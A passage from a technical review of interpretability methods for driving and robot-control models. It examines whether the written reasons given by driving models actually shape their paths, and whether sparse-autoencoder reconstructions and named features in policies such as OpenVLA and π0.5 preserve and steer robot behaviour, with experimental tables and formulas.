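The low precision partly reflects the strict threshold. An object whose removal changes the planned speed by 1.9 m/s, nearly 7 km/h, counts as irrelevant. So do two cars that would each be enough to make PlanT wait, because removing only one of them changes nothing. An earlier paper, *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026), avoided the second problem by adding objects one at a time to an empty road. Even so, the removal test is a much better reference than a ranking with no measured floor, and attention matched it poorly in all but the simplest scenes.

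### Editing the written reasons

A driving model may generate a sentence such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane" before it outputs a path. This sentence is also an explanation, and researchers can test its two claims: that the decision to nudge right shapes the path, and that the truck is the reason for the decision.

Manalu and colleagues tested the first claim by editing the text but not the images. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, swapped in a decision from another scene, had a language model change the decision to a different one, or negated the decision with a fixed template. The table shows how far each edit moved the path on average, in metres, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras.

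| Model and recordings | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
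| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, having some normal text matters more than what it means. For Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, all three changes of meaning have large effects, and deleting the text has almost none. Alpamayo-R1, an earlier version without the later model's reinforcement learning, responds strongly only to the rewritten decision.

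Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling between reasoning and action as weak, because even the largest effect of changing the reasoning's meaning is only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. This comparison makes the effects look small because driving without cameras is an extreme condition, whereas changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move a car by perhaps a metre. A fairer comparison would be the distance between the paths the model produces when it chooses each manoeuvre by itself.

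Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, reached a very different conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5, calling its reasoning "strongly causal". They replaced its reasoning text at every step while it drove along an empty simulated street. Text about a car ahead had a modest effect on a single prediction, shortening the predicted path by 0.39 m over two seconds. The effect accumulated in closed loop, and after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20.1 m less than usual. When they placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text to the effect that the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

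Both studies found that the meaning of the text matters more in Alpamayo-1.5 than in Alpamayo-R1 or ORION, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. In control tests, Nguyen and colleagues found that a passage that made ORION slow down worked just as well with its words in random order, and that repeating the word "depicts" worked almost twice as well. They caution that CARLA's images are unfamiliar to the Alpamayo models, which may make those models rely on the text more than they would on real roads.

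*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping the reasoning text left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged, but the test covered only one scene. Given the cases of the pedestrian and the stopped car, the text may well matter in some scenes but not others.

### When the words and the path disagree

Comparing the text with the path is easier than intervening. For scenes in which a model's text described a move to the left or right, Manalu and colleagues checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the described side in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-R1's did so in 59 of 121 scenes and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, both no better than chance.

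This reverses the order from the editing test. AutoVLA's path agrees with its text, but changing the text's meaning hardly moves the path, so both probably follow from the same images and driving instructions. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a stated reason is the real one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) states formally that consistency between a model's text and actions is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

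The Alpamayo scores may also be unfairly low, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) judged 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo-1.5 by hand. They set aside 50 texts as unreliable, mostly because the images didn't support them. The path matched the text in 74 of the other 100. They also automated the check, and adding the path's position relative to the lane made it more accurate with all four language models they tried as judges. Their sample isn't limited to moves to the left or right, so the 74% isn't directly comparable with 71 in 155, but their results suggest that the curve of the road accounts for some of the mismatches.

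Disturbing the cameras and watching how the model's path and explanation change has the same weakness as checking agreement. *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports that sensor disturbances moved Alpamayo-R1's path 5.3 times as far when they also changed its explanation. A severe disturbance could easily change both without one causing the other.

Manalu and colleagues tested the second claim, that the named object is the reason, by painting that object out of every frame and camera view. They prepared edits for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA, then had each model generate new text and a new path. In the edits they evaluated, the new text never treated the missing object as present, but the path didn't always change with the text. After one removal, Alpamayo-1.5's decision changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while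 its path stayed about the same.

The researchers describe the mismatches through examples and don't give a rate, so it is unclear how common they are. The updated text is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any model that describes its images competently will stop mentioning a truck that is no longer there. To test whether the truck was the reason for the manoeuvre, the researchers could remove an object of similar size that the text didn't mention and compare how far the path moves in each case. If removing the named objects doesn't move the path further, the text describes the scene but doesn't explain the driving.

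## Does a dictionary that reconstructs well preserve a robot's behaviour?

Researchers can test saliency maps and written reasons by changing what a model sees or writes. An SAE describes activations inside the model, so testing one means changing those activations. Before interpreting the SAE's features, it helps to check whether they contain the information the policy needs to act. Researchers can do this by replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction and running the policy.

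### Running the policy on the reconstruction

The usual way to judge an SAE is offline, on stored activations, by the fraction of variance it explains:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x_n$ is a stored activation, $\hat{x}_n$ its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0.

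The closed-loop test replaces one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction at every step of a rollout, and the later layers use the reconstruction as input. The test doesn't edit any features, so a lossless SAE would leave the success rate unchanged. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, ran this test on the four LIBERO suites, with ten rollouts per task. Their SAEs used about 64 active features per activation.

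| Part of the policy | Layer | Variance explained | Success, original | Success, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 (last) | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, backbone | Four layers | 0.963–0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | Four layers | 0.959–0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

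The SAE with the best offline score made OpenVLA fail every time, while one that explained only 95.9% of the variance did not measurably harm π0.5's performance. An unlucky training run doesn't explain the failures. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs for OpenVLA's last layer from three random seeds, the success rate on one suite averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 76% for the original policy.

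### What the last 0.1% can contain

Variance explained weights each direction in an activation by how much it varies, not by how much the robot's action depends on it. Suppose one coordinate encodes the gripper's height and another encodes the colour of the wall, and both vary equally. One SAE slightly shrinks the height, and another shrinks the colour by the same amount. Both explain the same amount of variance, but only the first misplaces the gripper. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that this can happen even in two dimensions, with equal error and equally sparse codes. The problem also occurs in language models. Across 48 dictionaries for a model that calls software tools, *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between reconstruction error and the gain in correct calls.

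OpenVLA's layer 16 may be an extreme case. Only about 1,000 of the SAE's 32,768 features (3.1%) were ever active there. If a few directions with very large values account for nearly all the variance, an SAE can score 0.999 by reproducing those and still lose the small differences that determine the next movement. Scoring each direction separately would show whether this happened.

Another option is to train the dictionary to keep behaviour as well as activations. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, adds a third term to the training loss:

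$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the sparse code, $\ell$ contains the agent's original scores for each action, and $G$ is a linear map that predicts those scores from $z$. This loss trains the SAE to keep information about the action. But $G$ bypasses the agent's later layers, so even when the loss is low, the reconstruction could still lead to a different action when passed through those layers.

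### From a wrong token to a stalled arm

Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failures to how it produces actions. The model outputs each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins. A small error in an early layer can change which bin is chosen, and the mistakes then compound from step to step. Failed rollouts typically ended with the arm barely moving. If the arm stays still, the next camera image is the same as the last, so the policy keeps outputting the same action. Jin and colleagues suggest that π0.5 avoids this because it generates continuous blocks of motion, which a small error shifts only slightly.

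Some arithmetic shows how little error this requires. A task of 100 steps involves 700 token choices. If one choice in a thousand is bad enough to ruin the attempt, and the choices are independent, the chance of success is

$$0.999^{700} \approx 0.50$$

OpenVLA kept about the same share of its original success with the last layer reconstructed (34.8 out of 68). If one choice in a hundred is ruinous, the chance is below 0.1%.

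Smaller errors can add up too, depending on how the policy responds. Let $e_t$ be the hand's distance from its intended path. Suppose that the reconstruction pushes the hand off by $\delta$ at every step, always in the same direction, and that the policy's reaction multiplies the existing error by $a$:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \delta$$

Suppose the SAE adds the same error, $\delta = 0.2$ mm, at each of 100 steps under three different policies. A policy that corrects a tenth of its existing error at each step ($a = 0.9$) is never more than 2 mm off. With no correction ($a = 1$), the hand ends up 20 mm away, which could easily miss the rim of a bowl. If the policy increases the existing error by 2% at each step ($a = 1.02$), the hand ends up 62 mm away.

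In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found the same failure in OpenVLA. Their SAEs explained 87% to 96% of the variance, but success was 0% at every layer except the last. They then switched to OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same seven-billion-parameter language model but outputs continuous numbers. They quote 99.2% success with an SAE in place, but their average over all 32 layers and four suites is 80.1%, compared with 95.4% for the policy without an SAE. They conclude that the action format determines whether SAEs can be used this way.

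This comparison is good evidence that the format matters, but the two models also differ in other ways. OpenVLA-OFT predicts eight steps in a single pass, so a wrong token can't affect the next one, and the policy makes far fewer separate decisions. The effect of depth is also reversed, since OpenVLA worked with reconstructed activations only at its last layer, whereas OpenVLA-OFT's success declined after layer 20. The bin explanation is incomplete too. Neighbouring bins stand for almost the same movement, so an error of one bin should be nearly harmless. The errors must therefore sometimes be larger than one bin or repeatedly go in the same direction. Counting how many bins each token moves on recorded frames would settle this.

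If errors compound, success should fall more on longer tasks. Grant and colleagues' results for π0.5 partly fit this prediction. Reconstructing its action expert lowered success by 15.7 percentage points on LIBERO-10, the suite with the longest tasks, but by only 2.8 on Spatial. Task length doesn't explain all the differences, though. Success fell more on Goal than on Object (10.1 points against 5.7), although another policy they studied took fewer steps on Goal tasks than on Object tasks.

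### Averaging over action tokens

π0.5's action expert keeps a separate activation for each of the 50 actions it is planning. A per-token SAE encodes each one separately. A mean-pooled SAE encodes only their average, and the test then copies its one reconstruction to all 50 positions. Grant and colleagues compared the two in five policies. X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 are smaller models than OpenVLA that, like π0.5, generate continuous motion. The reconstruction error in the table is for the per-token SAEs.

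| Policy | Original | Per-token SAE | Mean-pooled SAE | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 0.018 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 0.072 |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 0.008 |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 0.002 |
| GR00T N1.5, action network | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 0.010 |

Pooling severely harms the performance of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, improves X-VLA's and makes little difference to the other two. According to Grant and colleagues, the first two policies store different information at each position, such as which phase of the movement it belongs to, while the others store nearly the same information at every position. This explains why pooling does little harm in X-VLA, but not why the per-token SAE does so much harm there. Perhaps the per-token SAE's errors vary between positions and make the planned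 actions inconsistent, and pooling removes that variation. Reconstruction error is again a poor guide to behaviour, since X-VLA's error was a ninth of OpenVLA-OFT's but its success fell three times as far.

They also trained per-token SAEs with a penalty on differences between the codes for consecutive time steps. These SAEs still explained at least 97% of the variance in π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T, but the success rate was lower than with the ordinary per-token SAE in all five policies. In X-VLA, it fell from 51% to 24%. At the layer of π0.5 they examined, consecutive codes had become almost identical, so the later layers could no longer use them to determine how far the movement had progressed.

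The best kind of SAE also depends on which information it must preserve. Grant and colleagues replaced X-VLA's instruction with filler words, then added back the change that the real instruction would have caused in the language pathway's activations. Without an SAE, the robot did the chosen task in 50 of 90 attempts. It did so in 54 with a per-token SAE but in only 2 with a mean-pooled one, even though pooling had worked better in the network that generates X-VLA's actions.

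### Replacing activations or adding to them

Copying one vector to every position erases the differences between positions, even if the SAE reconstructs the average perfectly. Part of the collapse could therefore come from how the test writes the reconstruction back.

Let $h_s$ be the activation at position $s$, $\bar{h}$ the average over positions and $r(\bar{h})$ the SAE's reconstruction of that average. The replacement method sets every position to $r(\bar{h})$. Grant and colleagues also tried a residual write-back, which adds the SAE's change to the original activations. They remark that a per-token SAE would give the same result either way, which implies a rule of this form:

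$$h'_s = h_s + \big( r(\bar{h}) - \bar{h} \big)$$

With this change, each position keeps its own difference from the average, and the SAE adds only its error on the average. This raised success with a mean-pooled SAE from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% in GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA.

These figures come from one matched test per model. GR00T and X-VLA averaged above 80% with pooling but also started near zero here, so their tests used settings where pooling did unusually badly. The OpenVLA-OFT result is more representative, and suggests that most of that model's collapse came from erasing the differences between positions. Grant and colleagues didn't run the residual version on π0.5, which had the lowest success rate with a mean-pooled SAE of the five policies.

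Jin and colleagues use another kind of residual write-back when they edit features. If $z$ is the original code and $z'$ the edited one, they set

$$h' = h + \text{Dec}(z') - \text{Dec}(z)$$

where $\text{Dec}$ is the SAE's decoder. This keeps everything the SAE failed to capture, so the edit is the only change. It is a sensible way to study a feature, but it can't test reconstruction. With no edit, $h'$ equals $h$ exactly, and even an untrained dictionary would pass. In OpenVLA's last layer, switching off randomly chosen features this way left success at 68.7%, while plain reconstruction cut it to 34.8%. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the features account for the policy's behaviour, because much of what the policy needs may be in the part that the SAE missed.

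Dropping the reconstruction error matters less when a model makes one decision per image. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) edits SAE features in a system that detects defects in images, and the edits still helped when the system ran on the reconstruction alone.

### Is it the dictionary or the policy?

A failed test can mean that the SAE lost something important, or that the policy fails under any disturbance of that size. To separate these explanations, Grant and colleagues kept the same policy, π0.5, and changed how many features its per-token SAEs could use at once. With 32 features, the policy succeeded in 109 of 240 rollouts (45%). With 128, it succeeded in 205 of 240 (85%), about the same as the original policy. Because the policy didn't change, the difference shows that the test responds to the quality of the dictionary.

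A pass can be misleading if the layer has little effect on the robot's behaviour. In SmolVLA, the researchers could intercept only part of each layer's contribution. Setting that part to zero in a single layer still left success between 60% and 83% on the Goal suite, compared with 74.8% for the original model. An SAE that output only zeros would have done nearly as well in some layers, so pooling's apparent lack of effect on SmolVLA is weak evidence about the quality of either SAE. Passes in the later layers of π0.5's backbone can also be misleading because, as Jin and colleagues point out, changes there reach fewer layers of the action expert. Switching off 16 random features at once cut success on Goal to 8% at layer 0 but left it at 96% at layer 16.

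One remedy is to measure the success rate when the layer outputs only its average activation, and to score the SAE relative to that floor:

$$\text{Recovered} = \frac{\text{SR}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \text{SR}_{\text{average}}}{\text{SR}_{\text{original}} - \text{SR}_{\text{average}}}$$

If the denominator is close to zero, that layer can't be used to judge an SAE.

Another useful test would be to replace the SAE's error with a random error of the same length. If the random error does equal damage, the policy is fragile at that layer, but if the policy still works, the SAE has lost something specific. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) makes this comparison for a language model and finds that ordinary SAE errors have about the same effect as its random baseline. Jin and colleagues ran a related control, using random changes as large as those from partially suppressing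 one feature. These lowered π0.5's success from 99% to 89% and had no clear effect on OpenVLA. We would expect the opposite if OpenVLA were simply the more fragile policy, but the changes weren't scaled to the reconstruction error, so the question remains open.

Compounding errors need a separate control. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) studies a policy that can't sense its arm's position. On recordings it matched the demonstrations about as well as the full policy did, but in live runs it succeeded in only 18.2% of attempts on LIBERO's Object suite. The researchers saved the simulator's state just before failed grasps and restarted from there. The full policy rescued 94.4% of these attempts and the impaired one 5.6%. Researchers could test an SAE the same way, by saving states from a failing rollout and continuing from each with and without the reconstruction. If only the original policy can finish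 the task, the arm hasn't yet drifted too far, and the reconstruction prevents success from that point on. If neither can finish, earlier errors had already ruined the attempt.

The SAE's reconstruction may also get worse as the arm drifts. Grant and colleagues trained the SAEs in their pooling comparison only on successful rollouts, so a failing one could produce activations unlike any in the training data. At X-VLA's first layer, an SAE trained on LIBERO explained 99% of the variance on LIBERO but only 34% in simulations of a different robot. A drifting arm is a much smaller change than a new robot, but recording the variance explained at each step of the failing rollout, instead of only on stored data, would show whether the reconstruction deteriorates before or after the arm goes wrong.

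## Do named features mean and do what their names say?

Even when an SAE preserves a policy's behaviour, its features' names can be wrong. A name such as "gripper about to close" implies that the feature is active just before the gripper closes and that the policy uses the feature to close it. Researchers can check the first claim against recordings and the second by changing the feature, and a feature can pass either test and fail the other.

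### Checking names against the simulator

Features are usually named by eye, but Ahmed and colleagues use a fixed rule in MIND, their system for detecting and explaining robot failures. They wrote a list of possible names before looking at any feature. State concepts describe the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the upcoming action, such as "move down". In simulation, the simulator supplies the correct label for every frame.

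A feature's precision for a concept is the share of its firings on which the concept is true, and its recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires. Ahmed and colleagues name each feature after the concept with the highest recall, considering only concepts with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05. They then repeat the check on rollouts that were not used to choose the name. The feature must fire at least 50 times in these rollouts, across at least five of them, and no single rollout may supply more than half of the firings. For OpenVLA, these rollouts included new starting positions and a task absent from the SAE's training data.

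In each suite, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names at the new starting positions. The same rule produced no names for individual neurons, raw activation coordinates, random directions or shuffled labels. It also produced none in an untrained copy of OpenVLA, which receives the same images, so the names must depend on something the policy learned.

The baselines did better on policies with a separate action expert. LingBot-VLA is a policy for two-armed robots whose action expert, like π0.5's, produces continuous motion. The table counts the concepts for which at least one name passed testing.

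| Policy and task | Concepts | SAE features | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lift a pot | Decisions | 28–29 | 18–25 | 10 |
| LingBot-VLA, lift a pot | States | 9–10 | 4 | 4 |
| LingBot-VLA, press a bell | Decisions | 11–19 | 9–11 | 10 |
| LingBot-VLA, press a bell | States | 4–5 | 3 | 2 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | Both | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |

Raw coordinates do nearly as well as the SAE on LingBot-VLA's decisions, probably because many directions in an action expert track the motion it is generating. Some concepts are so easy to read that even random directions pass the test. On a physical robot running π0.5, more than 3,000 random directions in the action expert passed for concepts that hold across a whole block of actions, such as an open hand. High precision is therefore strong evidence for a feature's name only when the baselines don't reach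 it too.

Because the recall threshold is low, a feature named "bowl grasped" can be inactive in 95% of the frames in which the robot is holding the bowl. When the feature is active, the bowl is almost certainly in the gripper, but its inactivity is very weak evidence that the robot isn't holding the bowl.

### Are most features memorised?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found some general features that they could use to steer a policy, but most features matched particular training sequences. Ahmed and colleagues summarise the results as showing that at most one feature in ten was general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA.

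Ahmed and colleagues blame the method used by Swann and colleagues, who averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before training the SAE. A person then named each feature by inspecting the episodes in which it fired. Image patches far outnumber action tokens, so the average mostly reflects the scene's appearance, which may be specific to one episode. A brief signal at a single action token would almost vanish. MIND's SAE instead encodes each token separately.

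This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of results disagree less than they seem to. MIND's dictionary for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, and at most 59 of them kept their names in any suite, which is also fewer than one in 200. The others aren't necessarily memorised, since a feature can be general without matching any concept on the list. But MIND shows only that a useful number of general features exist, not that most features are general. Its ablations also don't include an SAE trained on averaged tokens. Applying both ways of judging features to both kinds of SAE, on the same policy, would show how much the averaging matters.

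The share of features labelled as memorised also varies between policies. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) used one procedure to classify the features of seven policies. In X-VLA, it labelled 99% of the features for the current image as memorised, but only 37% of those for actions. The figures were 64% and 44% for π0.5, and 10% and 30% for LingBot-VA, which predicts future images before it acts. Mai and colleagues call their labels weak because a classifier trained on a hand-checked sample assigned them, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

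Swann and colleagues report that fine-tuning on small datasets increases memorisation, while larger datasets make general features more common. The *CoinRun* agents showed the same pattern, with features that were much easier to interpret after training on many levels. If a policy has memorised its demonstrations, an accurate dictionary should contain memorised features.

### Pushing the arm with a feature

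Ahmed and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA acts through a named feature by holding the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value throughout a live rollout and counting the steps on which the arm moved in the named direction. The policy attempted the unseen task from six to eight starting positions per suite. For five of the 14 cases, the table shows the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named direction.

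| Suite and name | No clamp | Named feature | Other features | Random direction | Direction fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, move −x | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Object, move up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Spatial, move down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Object, move down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

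In 12 of the 14 cases, clamping the feature raised the share from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Both exceptions were "move down". The 14 cases cover only seven different motions, since some recur in several suites. The result is still strong because, in those 12 cases, clamping other features to the same multiple or pushing equally hard in a random direction barely changed the share. A strong push alone therefore doesn't explain the movement.

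A direction fitted to the labels by regression steered the arm about as well as the SAE's direction, so steering doesn't require an SAE. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) also uses linear probes, both to read a policy's features and to steer them. The SAE's advantage is that it found its directions without labels.

Some details weaken the link between name and effect. When no name for a motion had held up on new rollouts, Ahmed and colleagues clamped the best-matching feature, so some of the 14 may have failed the first test. Features with the same name can also behave differently. In the Spatial suite, the best single feature for "move −x" raised the share to 0.99, but pushing along the sum of all the features with that name raised it only to 0.20. The clamp also exceeds any value the feature naturally reached, so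 the test shows that the feature can drive the arm but leaves open whether the policy normally relies on it.

### A feature that pushes the wrong way

In π0.5, the same procedure moved the arm in the opposite direction. Clamping a feature named "move +x" lowered the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave a share of 0.48. Yet the name had been correct at least 90% of the time on held-out rollouts.

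Ahmed and colleagues looked for the cause by computing the gradient of the action with respect to the activations in a middle layer of the action expert. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations moves the arm most strongly in the way the feature's name describes. All nine named features they tested and four probes trained on the labels pointed slightly against the gradient, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.26. Two random directions in this 1,024-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the disagreement is small but larger than expected by chance.

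Some features did align with the gradient for +x. Of the 20 best aligned, 14 were labelled "move −x", but with a precision of only 0.04 to 0.37, far too low to justify the label. Clamping one of them moved the arm towards +x on every step, and task success fell from 100% to zero.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the inversion comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions, since the supervised probes show it too. They think the name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts, but with the sign reversed.

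Another possibility is that these features track a draft of the action and not the decision. At each step in which π0.5 refines noise into motion, the action expert receives the current draft as input. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $a$ the final action and $s$ the progress from 0 to 1, the standard form of this training uses drafts

$$x_s = (1-s)\,\varepsilon + s\,a$$

and teaches the network to move the draft at the velocity $a - \varepsilon$, which is the same as

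$$v = \frac{a - x_s}{1 - s}$$

The draft enters this formula with a minus sign. If the hand should move 2 mm to the right and the draft has it moving 1 mm, the correction goes right. But if clamping a feature raises the network's internal value for the draft to 5 mm, the correction goes left. Near the end of the process, the draft is almost identical to the action, so a feature that tracks the draft would predict the action very well. A supervised probe could pick up the same signal, which would explain why it has the same reversed sign.

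Measurements from the physical robot fit this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues report that 57 to 59% of the variance in the action expert at the last refinement step is a copy of the action it writes, and they warn that names there mix the decision with this fed-back input. At the first step, when the draft is pure noise, their rule found no names in the action expert for concepts read at a single token. They don't use these results to explain the inversion in simulation. They could test the explanation by changing the draft while keeping the camera image and instruction fixed. If the "move +x" feature followed the draft, its name would predict the motion well but wrongly describe what the feature does.

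### Switching features off

Clamping a feature tests whether it can change the motion. To test whether the policy needs a feature, Jin and colleagues switched features off one at a time. Live rollouts take too many resources to test all of an SAE's thousands of features this way, so they first needed a way to choose candidates.

They reduced the path of the robot's hand to the fewest points whose connecting straight lines stay close to it. These points tend to fall at moments such as a grasp or a release. They grouped similar moments within each task, using the images, the state of the arm and how far the rollout had progressed. The event-aligned ranking favours features whose activity spikes, rises or falls within five steps of such a moment, and ignores their average activity. Two other rankings use only average activity, either near events or over whole rollouts, and a fourth set consists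 of random features that are active at least sometimes.

The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, after switching off one feature from each set. Each figure is an average over the top three or five features.

| Part of the policy | Original success | Event-aligned | Active near events | Active throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
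| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.7–96.8% | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | −96.4 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −0.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | −95.6 | −96.2 | −96.2 | −23.4 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | −96.4 | −96.2 | −96.4 | −8.1 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | −81.2 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −7.1 |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity predicts its importance much better than its average activity does. Switching off a very active feature normally changes the activations more, but switching off the most active features did little harm, so the size of the edit is unlikely to explain the 19-point drop.

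In π0.5's action expert, removing nearly any highly ranked feature reduced success to about zero, so the test can't show which ranking is better. Removing random features reduced success far less, but they aren't a fair control here because they tend to be less active and removing them changes less.

Jin and colleagues therefore also compared edits of equal size, on a different set of SAEs. In the last layer of the action expert, reducing the top event-aligned feature to 60% of its value lowered the success rate from 99% to 77%. An equal change along a principal component, one of the directions in which the activations vary most, lowered it to 79.5%. Changing a single raw coordinate lowered it to 83%, and changing a direction chosen from 64 random ones lowered it to 89%. The SAE feature edit therefore reduced success the most, but only slightly more than the principal component edit. In OpenVLA,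 none of these milder edits had a measurable effect.

Features chosen for an event in one task also affect performance in another. Jin and colleagues selected 30 features in each model, each for its response to an event in one task, and suppressed each feature in that task and in a different one. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other, and π0.5's fell by 24.0 and 26.9. A feature chosen for the release of a mug may therefore contribute to reaching or grasping in general. Jin and colleagues used a vision-language model to label the events, but they say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

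### Lifting the bowl higher

The success rate may miss changes in how a robot moves, so Jin and colleagues also measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. They scaled features in π0.5's action expert, testing three ranked and three random features in each of two tasks. At 1.5 times normal strength, one ranked feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm in one task, and one random feature raised it by 6.1 cm in the other. Every attempt at that strength still succeeded.

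If the experiment had tested only the selected feature, a 7.2 cm increase would have looked like good evidence for naming it "lift height". The random feature shows that the name would be premature, because the best of six candidates per task may raise the bowl for reasons unrelated to its ranking.

They then ran a stricter test with two other features and 30 new starting states per task. Amplifying one feature by half raised a bowl by 0.9 cm, which was 2.2 cm more than amplifying a random feature did. Doubling it raised the bowl by only 0.6 cm. Amplifying the other feature raised a milk carton, but no more than amplifying a random feature did. When they gave the policy an unrelated instruction, amplifying the bowl feature did not make the robot lift the bowl higher. The feature's effect seems to depend on the rest of the movement, which a name like "lift" would leave out.

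### Names taken from words

Häon and colleagues avoid both SAEs and rollouts when they choose names. In a transformer, each feed-forward layer adds up fixed vectors $w_i$, with weights that depend on the input $x$:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The vectors lie in the same space as the model's final output, so the researchers could convert each one into a list of the words it makes most likely. In the vision-language model underlying π0, one vector's list includes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". The researchers collected vectors whose words suggested "fast", "slow", "high" or "low" and set those vectors' weights to a fixed value while the robot moved.

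In simulation, the "fast" vectors made OpenVLA's hand move 28% further on average than the "slow" ones. On a physical arm running π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, only two of the four sets of vectors had the effects their names describe. The "low" vectors gave the lowest path and the "slow" vectors the slowest motion, but the "high" and "fast" vectors, like random vectors, changed little. This could be because the policy's default motion already counts as high and fast, as Häon and colleagues suggest.

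Jin and colleagues tried the method with π0.5 on a robot choosing between red and yellow poker chips. They amplified six vectors associated with each colour, with ten rollouts per condition. The results overlapped with those for random vectors, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Choosing a target may be harder than changing speed, and the earlier results came from a different model, so this experiment is evidence about how widely the method works and doesn't refute those results.

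### Features with several dimensions

A name can also fail because one quantity is spread over several features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes dictionaries in which each feature is a small block of directions. An SAE feature has a single strength $z_g$, but a block has a short list of numbers, so the reconstruction becomes

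$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g, \qquad z_g \in \mathbb{R}^b$$

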